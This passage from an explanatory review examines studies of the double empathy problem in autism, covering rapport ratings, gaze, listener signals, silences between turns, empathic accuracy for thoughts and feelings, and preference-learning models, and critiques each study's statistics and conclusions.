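| The other three people | Autistic participants | Non-autistic participants |
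|---|---|---|
| All of the participant's own neurotype | 415 | 415 |
| Two of the same neurotype, one of the other | 390 | 418 |
| All of the other neurotype | 339 | 424 |

Autistic people in all-autistic groups felt as much rapport as non-autistic people in all-non-autistic groups. This is hard to explain if autistic people have a deficit that affects every encounter, and it makes it unlikely that they simply give low ratings. Their ratings were 76 points lower when they were the only autistic person in a group than when everyone was autistic. Non-autistic people's ratings hardly changed, and if anything rose slightly.

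The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it appears from the table. The bottom row is based on seven autistic and six non-autistic people. The test of whether rapport depended more on company for autistic people than for non-autistic people, which is also the test for a mismatch effect, was not significant for the total score (p = .145). The asymmetry was significant for ratings of ease and enjoyment, but Foster and colleagues did not correct for testing five separate ratings and call these results preliminary. The four types of group also did not differ significantly in total rapport, although all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did.

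The asymmetry, if real, fits poorly with Milton's account, since he called the problem double and expected it to shock non-autistic people more. The researchers also expected a non-autistic person among three autistic people to feel out of place. They suggest that non-autistic people may have stayed relaxed because most of their past encounters had gone well, whereas autistic people had worse memories and may have been masking. Many participants were students, who may also have given generous ratings because they knew autistic people were present and wanted to seem inclusive.

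But Milton's claim requires only misunderstanding to be mutual, not discomfort. If a non-autistic person thinks a conversation went well while the autistic partner found it a strain, the non-autistic person has misjudged the partner. Only the autistic partner would then give a low rating, though both may have misunderstood. Foster and colleagues did not ask participants to guess how the others felt, so their study cannot show whether this happened. It does count against a version of the theory in which both sides find mixed company equally hard.

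The Texas conversations showed a different asymmetry. Only the non-autistic men's wish to meet again clearly depended on their partner's neurotype, even though they did not know who was autistic. Saying whom they would choose to see again may be a harsher test than rating a five-minute activity with blocks.

Foster and colleagues also compared how the groups had worked, using measures they chose only after the experiment. Someone built a separate tower in six of the 13 mixed groups and four of the ten non-autistic groups, but in none of the autistic groups. Nobody in an autistic group sat out the task or began the tower again. The instructions did not say whether to cooperate or compete, so a separate tower does not necessarily mean that people were getting on badly.

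### Eye contact, nods and silence

In *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, Rifai, Fletcher-Watson and colleagues (2022) looked for the behaviour that makes an autistic conversation feel good or bad. They went back to the films of people retelling the story about the bear, and measured how much of the time the two people looked at each other's faces and how often the listener nodded or made a sound such as "mm-hmm". Linguists call these listener signals backchannels.

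| | Non-autistic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autistic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (out of 500) | 406 | 333 | 375 |
| Time looking at each other | 18.7% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| Listener signals per minute | 13.6 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

Autistic pairs gave the fewest listener signals but reported more rapport than mixed pairs. Rifai and colleagues infer that autistic people may depend less on these signals for rapport, which is plausible. Within each kind of pair, the number of signals had no significant connection with rapport. Later papers have nonetheless cited the study as evidence that fewer signals go with higher rapport in autistic pairs.

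The correlation between mutual gaze and rapport was 0.45 in non-autistic pairs, 0.41 in mixed pairs and 0.21 in autistic pairs. With only about 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic pairs, the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The reported p value of .042 for non-autistic pairs matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .08. In the mixed pairs from the same films, non-autistic partners rated their rapport at 374 on average and autistic partners at 290, which hints at one-sided discomfort, though there were only nine of each.

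Autistic and non-autistic pairs also differ in how quickly they reply. In most conversations, people answer each other after about a fifth of a second. Wehrle, Spaniol and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*, recorded nine autistic and 14 non-autistic pairs in Cologne. Each pair got to know each other, compared abstract figures and then discussed the task. The average gap between one speaker's turn and the next, with overlaps counted as negative gaps, was 512 milliseconds in autistic pairs and 188 in non-autistic pairs. The difference was largest in the first conversation.

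A longer silence disrupts a conversation only if someone takes it as a sign of trouble. Suppose a woman asks a new acquaintance to lunch and he takes most of a second to answer. She may think he is looking for an excuse if she is used to quick answers, but think nothing of it if she usually takes that long herself. Two people who both answer slowly could therefore have a comfortable conversation that sounds halting to an outsider, while either might seem reluctant to a faster partner. Wehrle and colleagues favour this interpretation but call it speculative, and they had not yet tested whether autistic listeners mind silences less.

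Their other results mostly fit it. Autistic pairs rated their rapport only a little lower (25.2, compared with 28.9 for non-autistic pairs) and got 90% of the figures right, compared with 93%. But they completed 7.6 sets of figures in ten minutes, while non-autistic pairs completed 10.8. The paper calls this "slightly more", which understates a 42% difference. A slower rhythm may be a disadvantage when speed matters, even if nobody minds it in casual conversation.

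The study had no mixed pairs, so it could not show what happens when people with different conversational rhythms talk to each other. Poursoroush and colleagues included mixed pairs in their study of video calls about tangrams. Silences between turns averaged 1,026 milliseconds in mixed pairs, 922 in autistic pairs and 912 in non-autistic pairs. This fits the mismatch account better than the idea that autistic people are slow whoever they talk to, but it conflicts with the Cologne result. Delays on the line, the different task or the small samples might explain the conflict. The researchers also found that non-autistic pairs reported less rapport when their turns overlapped more, but autistic pairs did not.

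So far, no one has found a behaviour that accounts for the differences in rapport. Efthimiou and colleagues tested eight, including smiles, laughter, listener signals and how jerkily people moved. Autistic people spoke for longer at a time, but none of the eight explained why they reported less rapport.

### What autistic adults say about one another

Autistic adults in interview studies often describe time with other autistic people as a relief. *'A certain magic'* (2024), a systematic review of such studies, found accounts of belonging and of being understood without having to explain. One person was fond of their non-autistic friends but felt they belonged among autistic people: "I feel like I understand people and they understand me." In *Peas in a pod* (2022), a set of interviews with people diagnosed late in life, a woman called Freya described finding a "tribe" online and, with it,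 a feeling of "being completely normal."

Many autistic people also say they mask less with each other. One participant in *I Accept Them, They Accept Me, We Enjoy Our Time Together* (2026) wrote, "I spend a lot of time acting, especially at work around neurotypical people," and added that it was easier to let go in front of other autistic people. Another said that autistic friends made it easy to speak up about needs and wants.

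These accounts explain how rapport could rise while accuracy stayed the same. Someone who no longer has to mask will be less tired and may enjoy the conversation more, whether or not they read the other person better. Someone who expects acceptance has less to fear from a misunderstanding. Friends who say plainly what they want do not have to infer it from each other's expressions, so they can understand each other well in daily life and still do badly in an experiment where they have to guess. Less masking might also improve accuracy, but the interviews cannot show whether it does.

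Interviewees also mostly describe friends and communities they chose, whereas experimenters pair strangers. People tend to leave support groups where they feel unwelcome, so those who describe a group are likely to have liked it. *Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults* (2025) cites a review of 52 qualitative studies in which most autistic people felt better for having contact with other autistic people. But the paper warns that autistic people vary too much for such contact to help everyone, and that acceptance may matter more than a shared neurotype. If so, a non-autistic friend who does not mind silence or bluntness could offer much the same relief.

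### Attempts to narrow the gap

Noah Sasson, one of the Texas researchers, told Technology Networks that the mismatch "may improve with increased familiarity and acceptance". In *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, Chapple, Davis and colleagues (2021) gave four mixed pairs time to get to know each other. Each person read John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* alone over a week and kept a diary about it. The pairs then met for an hour a week for four weeks to talk about the book or anything else, while an autistic researcher sat in and took notes.

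The researchers chose serious fiction because it gives people something to talk about other than themselves, and because its characters are hard to judge quickly. The novel also shows others mistreating Lennie, who is disabled, and excluding Crooks, a black stable hand. Participants said discussing the book prevented awkward silences and let them approach personal subjects through the characters. After one pair discussed the racism towards Crooks, the autistic man described racism he had experienced as a child in a choir. A non-autistic man in another pair said he had come to look forward to the meetings and almost forgot the study was about autism.

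In the second session, the autistic man who later spoke about the choir was upset that a dog had been shot in the story. His partner defended the killing and described drowning and hunting rabbits. The autistic man fell silent, and later recalled his partner's "almost gleeful manner". They recovered by talking about Curley, an aggressive character they both disliked, and similar behaviour they had encountered where they lived. A year later, the autistic man said his communication with non-autistic people outside the study had not improved. Three other participants said they had become more open to different views or tried harder to explain themselves.

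Chapple and colleagues conclude that the pairs overcame the double empathy problem, but four pairs are too few to show this. The study had no comparison group, so four hours of talk about another subject might have worked as well. It also did not measure how accurately participants understood each other, and all of them had volunteered to discuss a novel with someone of the other neurotype. The study is better evidence that mixed pairs can build rapport when they have time and a shared subject than that they need literature to do so.

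The evidence that attitudes matter is firmer. In *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners* (2021), some non-autistic adults completed autism acceptance training before meeting an autistic stranger, while a control group did not. Both partners were more interested in spending time together again when the non-autistic person had been trained. The autistic people received no training, so the trained partners presumably behaved differently towards them. However, greater interest in meeting again does not mean that either person read the other more accurately.

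## Guessing what another person was thinking and feeling

Psychologists test understanding by filming people, asking them afterwards what they were thinking or feeling, and having observers watch the film and guess their answers. Unlike a rating of rapport, a guess can be right or wrong. An observer whose guesses come close to the filmed person's own report has high empathic accuracy.

The filmed person's report can be wrong. People forget passing thoughts, and those with alexithymia may misreport their feelings. A low score may therefore mean that the observer misread the person or that the report was inaccurate. This matters most when researchers compare how well observers read autistic and non-autistic people, and less when they compare two groups of observers who watched the same people, because both groups' guesses are scored against the same reports.

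### Thoughts during a conversation

In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism*, De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema (2026) of Ghent University in Belgium used the method to test for a same-group advantage. They note that autistic observers had scored lower than non-autistic ones in earlier studies, especially when the film showed an unstructured conversation. But everyone in those films was non-autistic, so the results fitted the mismatch account as well as the deficit account.

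The Ghent researchers secretly filmed five pairs, each with one autistic and one non-autistic person. The two people in each pair got to know each other and then worked out the rules of a game. Afterwards they watched the recording and wrote down every thought they remembered having. The researchers selected 38 of these thoughts for the experiment.

The observers were 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults, who did not know that anyone in the films was autistic. They watched each clip once without interruption. During the second viewing, the clip stopped at each point where someone in it had reported having a thought, a red circle marked that person, and the observer guessed the thought. Four raters who did not know the aim of the study scored each guess 0 for no overlap with the real thought, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a close match. If the real thought was "Wow, this game is difficult",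 a guess of "This is hard" would presumably score 2, and "She seems nice" would score 0.

De Laet and colleagues, whose preprint was titled *Mutual (Mis)Understanding*, expected each group to read its own members more accurately, but they found no significant interaction between the observer's neurotype and the target's. Non-autistic observers were more accurate overall (p = .002), and autistic observers scored lower even when they watched other autistic people. A mismatch between neurotypes cannot explain that lower score, so the result favours the deficit account, although an experiment of this size could miss a modest mismatch effect.

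Both groups guessed thoughts better during the game than during the conversation, probably because a game limits what people are likely to be thinking about. Scores rose more for non-autistic targets (2.64 times as high as in the conversation) than for autistic targets (1.50 times as high). De Laet and colleagues suggest that autistic people's thoughts may follow the situation less closely and so be harder to predict. But they found no reliable difference when they compared the two kinds of target directly. Scores for autistic targets were about a third lower than for non-autistic targets in the game and about a fifth higher in the conversation. With five people of each neurotype, both gaps could come from the particular individuals.

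Observers nevertheless felt that autistic people were harder to read. They rated autistic targets about 7.6 points higher on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% interval from 2 to 13 points, assuming the model used the standard coding. Autistic observers shared this impression. When the researchers excluded everyone who had suspected that the films included autistic people, the remaining autistic observers found other autistic people harder to read and non-autistic people easier. This is the reverse of what autistic people usually say about their own lives.

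The observers also guessed how much each filmed person had enjoyed the meeting and how forced it had felt. De Laet and colleagues' figures suggest that these guesses were better than chance, with an average error of 5.33 points compared with 5.65 for simulated guessing. The researchers report that the guesses were no better than chance, but they seem to have tested for a difference in the wrong direction. The observers' advantage was tiny, so it hardly changes the practical conclusion that a short clip reveals little about how two people got on.

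A more serious limitation is that every autistic target was talking to a non-autistic partner. Some may have been masking, which could have hidden cues that another autistic person would notice. Observers also had to make sense of the partner, because people's thoughts in a conversation are often about what the other person has just said or done. Films of two autistic people together might give a different result.

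The selection of thoughts could matter too. The researchers asked autistic and non-autistic people how likely each thought was in its context, then dropped the most and least likely ones. This avoided thoughts that were too easy or too hard to guess, but it may also have removed thoughts that would seem obvious to one group and strange to the other.

De Laet and colleagues propose that an autistic person who knows that someone else is autistic may feel a shared identity, and may use their own reactions as a guide to that person's thoughts. The Ghent observers could not do this reliably, because they were poor at telling who was autistic. Five of the ten people in the films were autistic. On average, autistic observers picked out 4.1 people as autistic and non-autistic observers picked out 3.0, and neither group was better at picking the right ones. The proposal might explain why autistic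 people report understanding each other well, but the study gives it little support, because observers who had correctly identified a person's neurotype did not guess that person's thoughts significantly better.

### Feelings during a story

Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, asked observers to follow a storyteller's feelings instead of thoughts, and got a different result. The team, which included Simon Baron-Cohen, a co-author of the 1985 Sally-Anne study, recorded five autistic and five non-autistic adults telling stories from their own lives. They recruited 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic raters through the Cambridge Autism Research Database. Each rater watched one autistic and one non-autistic storyteller. Nobody told the raters which was which, according to PsyPost's *Psychology says autistic people who worry they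 can't read a room* (2026).

The storytellers had moved a slider between negative and positive to record how they felt, and the computer logged its position every half-second. The raters moved the same kind of slider while they watched. The accuracy score was based on the correlation between the two records, according to Alma Mater's *Searching for a "Double Empathy Solution"*, a summary of a talk by Rum. The correlation is 1 if the two sliders rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 if their movements are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

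A correlation measures whether the rater noticed changes in the storyteller's mood, not whether they judged the level of that mood correctly. Suppose the storyteller's slider goes from 40 to 50 to 60. A rater whose slider goes from 10 to 20 to 30 scores a perfect 1, although every rating is 30 points too low. Another rater, who goes from 60 to 50 to 40, is never more than 20 points off but scores −1.

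The table gives the average scores, calculated from the results for each storyteller in the study's supplement, *NUANCES OF DOUBLE EMPATHY IN AUTISTIC & NON-AUTISTIC PEOPLE*.

| | Non-autistic storytellers | Autistic storytellers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic raters | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Autistic raters | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The autistic raters did as well as the non-autistic raters with non-autistic storytellers and slightly better with autistic ones. Overall they were 0.04 ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.01 behind to 0.08 ahead. *When We Misread Autistic People* (Steigman, 2026), a press release about the study, is therefore right to emphasise that autistic participants were no worse at understanding other people's emotions. For these raters and storytellers, the data almost rule out a deficit like the one seen in Ghent.

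The press release's headline also says that misreading "may be a mismatch", but the evidence for that is weaker. The two diagonals of the table differ by about 0.09, which implies that a mismatch between rater and storyteller lowers the score by about 0.04. The interaction just missed significance (p = .059, d = 0.13), and the interval for this reduction runs from just below zero to 0.09. PsyPost reports a "small-to-medium own-group edge" for autistic raters. That may describe the gap for autistic storytellers alone, which is about a third of the standard deviation that remains after the model accounts for differences between raters and between storytellers.

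Almost all of this gap came from two storytellers whose feelings neither group could track. For one, autistic raters averaged 0.05 and non-autistic raters −0.22. For the other, both groups tended to move the slider the wrong way, with averages of −0.43 and −0.55. Scores this low might occur if a storyteller smiled while describing something painful, or if the storyteller's own slider did not reflect how they felt. Across the other three autistic storytellers, autistic raters had almost no advantage. The study is therefore stronger evidence that autistic raters misread two difficult people less badly than that autistic people read one another well.

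Scores varied far more between storytellers than between raters. Storytellers' average scores ranged from −0.49 to 0.78, and the two easiest to follow and the hardest were all autistic. In the researchers' model, differences between storytellers of the same neurotype account for about three-quarters of the remaining variation in scores, and stable differences between raters account for less than 2%. The variation among storytellers is why the large gap in the table between autistic and non-autistic storytellers was not significant (p = .40).

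It also makes the p value of .059 too low for generalizing to other storytellers. The model accounted for some storytellers being harder to follow than others, but not for one being especially hard for non-autistic raters for reasons unrelated to neurotype. A simple alternative is to calculate the gap between the two groups of raters for each storyteller, then compare the five gaps for autistic storytellers with the five for non-autistic ones. This gives a p value of about .2.

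The raters also judged 12 specific emotions, such as embarrassment and contentment. Neither the rater's neurotype nor the storyteller's made a significant difference, and there was no sign of a same-group advantage (p = .56, d = 0.03). Autistic raters initially seemed better at judging anger and alertness, but neither difference was significant after correction for testing 12 emotions. Some emotions may have been too easy to judge to reveal much difference between the groups. Both groups scored about 90 for disgust, perhaps because most stories contained little of it and everyone rated it low.

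Non-autistic raters were no more accurate than autistic raters, but they reported feeling more empathy for the storytellers and more interest in hearing another story. These differences are given as 0.67 and 0.43 of a standard deviation in the abstract, but as 0.48 and 0.34 in the supplement. Rum and colleagues suggest that autistic people may underestimate their own empathy. The ratings alone do not establish this, because autistic raters may really have felt less. The written comments are better evidence, because many autistic raters described trouble identifying the emotions and doubted their performance, while non-autistic raters mostly commented on the design of the task.

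### Tracking an emotion and sharing it

An earlier experiment at Brunel University London measured accuracy and shared feeling separately. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, showed 81 adults from the general population ten clips in which two autistic and two non-autistic narrators described events that had made them feel angry, afraid, happy, sad or neutral. The observers continuously rated how strong the narrator's emotion was. After each clip, they chose a name for the narrator's emotion and for their own, and marked on a drawing of the body where they felt something and how intensely.

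Observers tracked autistic narrators' emotions less accurately than non-autistic narrators' (p = .004). The average correlation for happiness was 0.78 with autistic narrators and 0.87 with non-autistic narrators, and for sadness it was 0.86 and 0.91. The groups did not differ significantly for anger, fear or the neutral stories. Observers were just as good at naming an autistic narrator's emotion, so they could recognise that the person was happy but were slightly worse at noticing when the happiness grew or faded.

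Non-autistic participants were equally likely to report feeling the same emotion as the narrator whether or not the narrator was autistic, and their bodily sensations matched the narrator's in location equally well. They reported stronger sensations while watching autistic narrators describe anger (0.91 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.59 for non-autistic narrators) and fear (0.95, compared with 0.55). All these sensations were faint, and a stronger sensation is not necessarily more accurate. Still, the results do not suggest that non-autistic people are indifferent to what autistic people feel.

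Cheang and colleagues overstate their findings when they describe them as compelling support for the double empathy problem. The study used ten clips for ten combinations of emotion and neurotype, so each comparison seems to be between only two clips. The autistic narrator's happy story may simply have been harder to follow than the non-autistic narrator's. In the Cambridge study, individual storytellers differed by far more than 0.09, so two narrators of each neurotype cannot represent autistic and non-autistic people in general.

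The study also lacked a group of autistic observers. Cheang and colleagues did not ask observers whether they had a diagnosis, and treated them as non-autistic because their average score on a questionnaire about autistic traits was below the clinical cut-off. They expected observers with more autistic traits to read autistic narrators better, but did not find this. This is weak evidence against the mismatch account, because the high-trait group averaged 28.9 on the questionnaire, well below the 35.2 typical of people with a diagnosis.

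Those observers did share the narrators' emotions less often, reporting the same emotion as the narrator after 41% of clips, compared with 52% in the middle group and 51% in the low-trait group. They also tended to name the narrator's emotion correctly less often, though that difference was not quite significant (p = .057). But they tracked the emotion's strength as well as the other groups did. Cheang and colleagues suspect that these observers had trouble labelling emotions rather than noticing them, perhaps because of alexithymia.

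### Why the results conflict

The trouble with labels suggests one reason autistic observers did worse in Ghent than in the Cambridge study. A sinking voice can show that someone's mood has dropped, but not that they are wondering whether they have offended their partner. To guess that thought, an observer has to imagine the situation from the other person's position and then put the thought into words. Autistic observers may find this harder than tracking a mood with a slider, or they may understand the thought but phrase it in a way that earns fewer points.

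Timing may also matter. Cheang and colleagues describe an experiment in which autistic people gave lower ratings of empathy than non-autistic people when asked after a film, but not when they rated it continuously. McKenzie, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, set out to compare autistic and non-autistic people on both tracking and more general measures of empathy, because a person may do well on one measure but not the others.

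Neither labelling nor timing fully explains the conflict. In Ghent, observers' alexithymia scores did not predict how accurately they guessed thoughts, and in the Cambridge study, autistic raters judged named emotions as accurately as non-autistic raters did. The two studies' observers may also have differed. The Cambridge raters were volunteers from a research database, with an average age of 49, who may have thought about emotions more than most people. The Ghent observers were all under 61 and had completed an intelligence test.

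The scoring method affects whether a same-group advantage appears. Rum and colleagues found a hint of one in the correlations between sliders but none in the judgements of specific emotions, even though the same people had watched the same stories. If they had used only one measure, they might have reached a different conclusion about the mismatch account.

The people in the films were also in different situations. The Ghent targets were reacting to a partner of the other neurotype and did not know anyone was recording them, whereas the Cambridge storytellers spoke about events they had chosen to share. Observers can use a story's plot to work out when something good or bad happens, even if the teller's face is hard to read, but they often have no such help with a casual conversation.

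Adding observers would do little to make the comparison between autistic and non-autistic storytellers more precise. If storytellers vary as much as they did in the Cambridge study, comparing five from each group gives a margin of error of about 0.5 on the correlation scale, however many people watch them. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 0.16, and each observer would still need to watch only one or two storytellers.

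## Predicting another person's preferences

People can usually say what they like more reliably than what they were thinking at a particular moment, so a guess about preferences has a clearer right answer than a guess about thoughts. In June 2026, Shannon Cahalan, Gabriela Rosenblau and colleagues published a study in *Nature Mental Health* in which people predicted how much autistic and non-autistic adolescents liked various foods and activities. Participants saw the real answer after each guess, so the researchers could measure both how accurate the guesses were and how quickly participants learned about someone.

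Autistic adolescents predicted the preferences of non-autistic adolescents better than those of other autistic adolescents, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Non-autistic adults were also better at predicting the preferences of non-autistic adolescents. The researchers suspect that autistic adolescents are harder for anyone to predict because their preferences vary more.

### A first guess and a correction

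The team's method builds on the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of learning from feedback. Frolichs, Rosenblau and Korn (2022), in *Incorporating social knowledge structures into computational models*, explain how they adapted it to learning about people. The guesser starts with a prediction, which may come from their own tastes or from what people in general like. When the answer arrives, the guesser subtracts the prediction from it to get the prediction error, then moves the next prediction by a fraction of that error:

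new prediction = old prediction + α × (answer − old prediction)

The fraction α is the learning rate. At a rate of 0 the guesser ignores the answer, and at 1 the guesser adopts it completely. Suppose the guesser predicts that a girl rated pizza 3 out of 6, but she rated it 5. The error is 2, so a guesser with a learning rate of 0.25 adds half a point, making the new prediction 3.5.

In the team's earlier tasks, no item came up twice for the same person, so this correction was useful only if the guesser applied it to other items. Frolichs and colleagues compared two ways of applying it. A coarse learner keeps one running prediction for each category, so after the pizza answer it would also predict 3.5 for burgers but would not change its prediction for vegetables. A fine-grained learner adjusts its prediction for every item according to how strongly people's ratings of that item correlate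 with their ratings of the item just seen. If ratings of pizza and burgers correlate at 0.6, the prediction for burgers rises by 0.25 × 2 × 0.6, or 0.3 points, from 3 to 3.3. If ratings of pizza and ice cream correlate at 0.2, the prediction for ice cream rises by only 0.1.

Either kind of learner may also consider what the average person likes. If the average adolescent rates burgers 4.5, the learned prediction is 3.3, and the guesser gives the two equal weight, the final prediction is 3.9. Frolichs and colleagues therefore had four learning models, coarse and fine-grained, each with and without the group average. A fifth model did no learning and based every prediction on the average alone.

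Researchers fit each model to the participants' guesses and see which comes closest, usually penalizing models that have more adjustable numbers. The best-fitting model describes the pattern in the guesses, but the participants may not have done anything like its calculations in their heads.

### The earlier finding that autistic adolescents rely on themselves

Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of social inferences in typical and autistic adolescents*, used similar models with 26 non-autistic and 20 autistic adolescents. In a brain scanner, participants predicted how each of three peers had rated 40 items on a scale from 1 to 10. The model that best described the non-autistic group combined the average adolescent's preferences with fine-grained learning. The best model for the autistic group included no learning and predicted each guess from how much the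 participant liked the item themselves.

*Using the cognitive rigidity-flexibility dimension to deepen our understanding*, a review of rigidity in autism, suggests that the autistic adolescents held on to a fixed point of view and did not consider feedback about the other person. That fits the deficit account, but the data were less clear than the review implies. Both groups had a median error of 2.49 points, and their errors shrank equally over the task. Someone who ignores all the feedback should not improve, unless the later items are easier. Rosenblau and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not firmly show that the two groups used different models, because the models' fit varied so much among the autistic participants.

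The non-autistic adolescents did generalize more when they described the peers afterwards. They mentioned categories such as types of food more often. The preprint reports that they also mentioned personality traits more often, but the test statistic for that difference corresponds to a p value of about .06, not the reported .004.

Non-autistic people also draw on their own tastes when predicting someone else's. *How teens learn about others* (Medical Xpress, 2017) summarizes an even earlier experiment by Rosenblau's group, in which non-autistic adolescents and adults both combined their own preferences with feedback.

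Another weakness of the 2019 models was their "average adolescent", which came from a general survey of 99 young people. The researchers had no comparable survey of autistic adolescents, so none of the models allowed for an autistic participant who expected the peers to be like the autistic people they knew. Such a participant's own preferences might have fitted best simply because they were the nearest substitute.

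### The larger study

Cahalan and colleagues began by surveying 255 autistic adolescents, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 228 non-autistic adults. Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, reports that the participants rated 120 foods and activities on a six-point scale of emoji faces. The autistic adolescents tended to rate candy, art supplies and writing supplies higher, and vegetables, salads and fitness equipment lower. Their ratings also varied more from person to person than those in either non-autistic group.

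The researchers then gave the guessing task to non-autistic adults and autistic adolescents. Each participant learned about either autistic or non-autistic adolescents, without knowing which. The table gives the number of guessers in each combination and the direction of the result.

| Guessers | Predicting non-autistic adolescents | Predicting autistic adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 98 people, more accurate | 93 people, less accurate |
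| Autistic adolescents | 83 people, more accurate | 119 people, less accurate |

Both groups guessed better with feedback, and the fine-grained model described both. This contradicts the 2019 conclusion that autistic adolescents rely on their own preferences and do not learn. According to *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, the study's preprint, each group drew on knowledge of people who shared its diagnostic status. Autistic adolescents apparently started from what autistic people tend to like, a strategy the earlier models could not have detected.

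Research from outside this group gives some support to the finding that autistic people learn in much the same way as non-autistic people. *Predicting emotional valence in autism*, a preregistered study of 44 adults, concluded that autistic and comparison adults learned associations and made predictions in largely similar ways, though a study this small could miss a subtle difference.

### Slower learning among some autistic adolescents

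Autistic adolescents varied a great deal in how they learned. Those with more autistic traits learned more slowly from feedback, and those who reported more behavioural rigidity, a strong need for sameness, made larger errors. The learning rate can make a considerable difference over a few trials. Suppose a first guess is two points too low and the next four answers are equally informative. After those answers, a guesser with a learning rate of 0.25 will be about 0.6 points too low, and one with a rate of 0.10 about 1.3.

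Of the study's results, this is the most favourable to the deficit account, because it concerns the guessers rather than the people they were guessing about. But it is a correlation, and the task was hard. Dolan reports that a few autistic participants could not finish because the rules were too demanding. In the 2019 study, autistic adolescents with higher cognitive ability made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.57), but there was no such link in the non-autistic group. Some of the slow learners in the 2026 study may have had trouble with the task itself more than with understanding another person.

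The 2026 study also cannot show whether autistic people learn more slowly than non-autistic people, because all the autistic guessers were adolescents and all the non-autistic guessers were adults. In the experiment that Medical Xpress describes, non-autistic adolescents were less accurate than adults and had lower learning rates, so any similar difference between the groups in the 2026 study could be due to age. Including non-autistic adolescents would have helped to separate the effects of age and autism.

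Age is less of a problem for the main result, because each group of guessers predicted autistic adolescents less accurately than non-autistic ones. If being young makes a guesser worse at predicting everybody, it cannot explain why autistic adolescents found other autistic adolescents harder to predict than non-autistic ones.

### Why variety makes everyone less accurate

Suppose five non-autistic adolescents rate candy 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and five autistic adolescents rate it 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both groups average 4. Someone who knows only these averages does best by guessing 4 for everyone. For the non-autistic adolescents, the errors are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.4. For the autistic adolescents, they are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1.2. An autistic guesser who knows only the autistic average will do no better than a non-autistic guesser who also knows it.

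People who guess from their own tastes do worse still. The table shows the average error for each strategy, leaving out guesses about oneself.

| How the guesser predicts | Non-autistic group | Autistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses 4 for everyone | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Non-autistic, guesses their own rating | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Autistic, guesses their own rating | 1.3 | 2.0 |

In this example, the largest errors come from autistic people who assume that other autistic people share their tastes. The same assumption causes smaller errors when they guess about non-autistic people, whose ratings are closer to the middle. Knowing that someone is also autistic therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether they like candy. Cahalan similarly told Dolan that the average autistic preferences are less likely to match those of any particular autistic person.

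Greater variety should lower accuracy most in the first guesses, before the guesser knows anything about the person. That fits the adults' results, since they made more errors about autistic adolescents at the beginning and then steadily improved.

In the survey, autistic adolescents' ratings were unusually consistent within a category, so someone who loved one kind of fast food tended to rate the others similarly. Careless answers would have weakened this pattern, so they are unlikely to be the only reason the adolescents' preferences looked varied. This consistency should also have made an autistic adolescent fairly predictable once the guesser had seen one or two answers from each category. Guessing by category might therefore have worked well, but neither group of guessers seems to have relied on it. The difficulty may have come partly from how people guessed, and not only from how varied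 the preferences were.

### Telling variety from mismatch

A mismatch between guesser and target would produce a different pattern of errors. In a modified version of the example, non-autistic adolescents rate candy 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, while autistic adolescents rate it 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The groups are equally varied, but the non-autistic group averages 3 and the autistic group 5. If all guessers assume that the other person is typical of the guesser's own group, their average error is 0.4 within their group and 2.0 outside it. Both groups therefore predict their own members more accurately than they predict members of the other group.

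The mismatch may also lie in how people communicate. *A Distinct Communication Strategies Model of the Double Empathy Problem* (Calderoli, Varriale and Kapczinski, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which empathy between an autistic and a non-autistic person deteriorates through a feedback loop. In the model, this happens only because the two prefer to communicate differently, and neither has a deficit. This mechanism could explain the problem Milton described, but a simulation cannot show that real conversations fail for this reason.

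The two explanations also differ on what should help. If non-autistic people mainly have the wrong idea of the average autistic person, correcting it should help a great deal. In the example with two different averages, it would cut their error from 2.0 to 0.4. If the main difficulty is that autistic people's preferences vary, teaching others about the average will help little, and asking the particular person what they like will work better.

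Cahalan and colleagues' results fit the variety explanation better than the mismatch explanation, because autistic adolescents were no better at predicting the preferences of their own group. But the results don't rule out some mismatch, since autistic and non-autistic adolescents differed in their average preferences, which should have given guessers at least a slight advantage with their own group at the start. The results imply only that any such advantage was smaller than the disadvantage of predicting someone from a more varied group. Testing the interaction between the guesser's group and the target's group could show whether there was also a mismatch effect.

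The team has given conflicting accounts of what the results mean for Milton's theory. The preprint concludes that they contradict the double empathy problem "with respect to social learning", but George Washington University's press release for the published paper, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), calls them new evidence for it. The press release is right that non-autistic people had more trouble predicting autistic people's preferences, and that the cause need not be a lack of empathy in autistic people. But the preprint's conclusion fits the data better, because the theory also attributes the trouble to a difference between the two people, and autistic adolescents had the same trouble predicting one another's preferences.

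That conclusion applies to a narrow kind of understanding. The guessers never met the adolescents or saw their faces, so mismatches in tone of voice, timing or gesture could not affect the results. They also received exact numerical answers, which people seldom get in everyday life. The guessers did not know whether they were learning about an autistic person, so the study cannot show whether knowing would have made their first guesses more or less accurate.

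## Why the two groups misread each other

Before comparing explanations for why autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, it helps to know whether Milton's claim is precise enough for an experiment to count against it. The preference study presented the same results as evidence both against the claim and for it, which would have been harder to do if the claim were more precise.

### A loose concept

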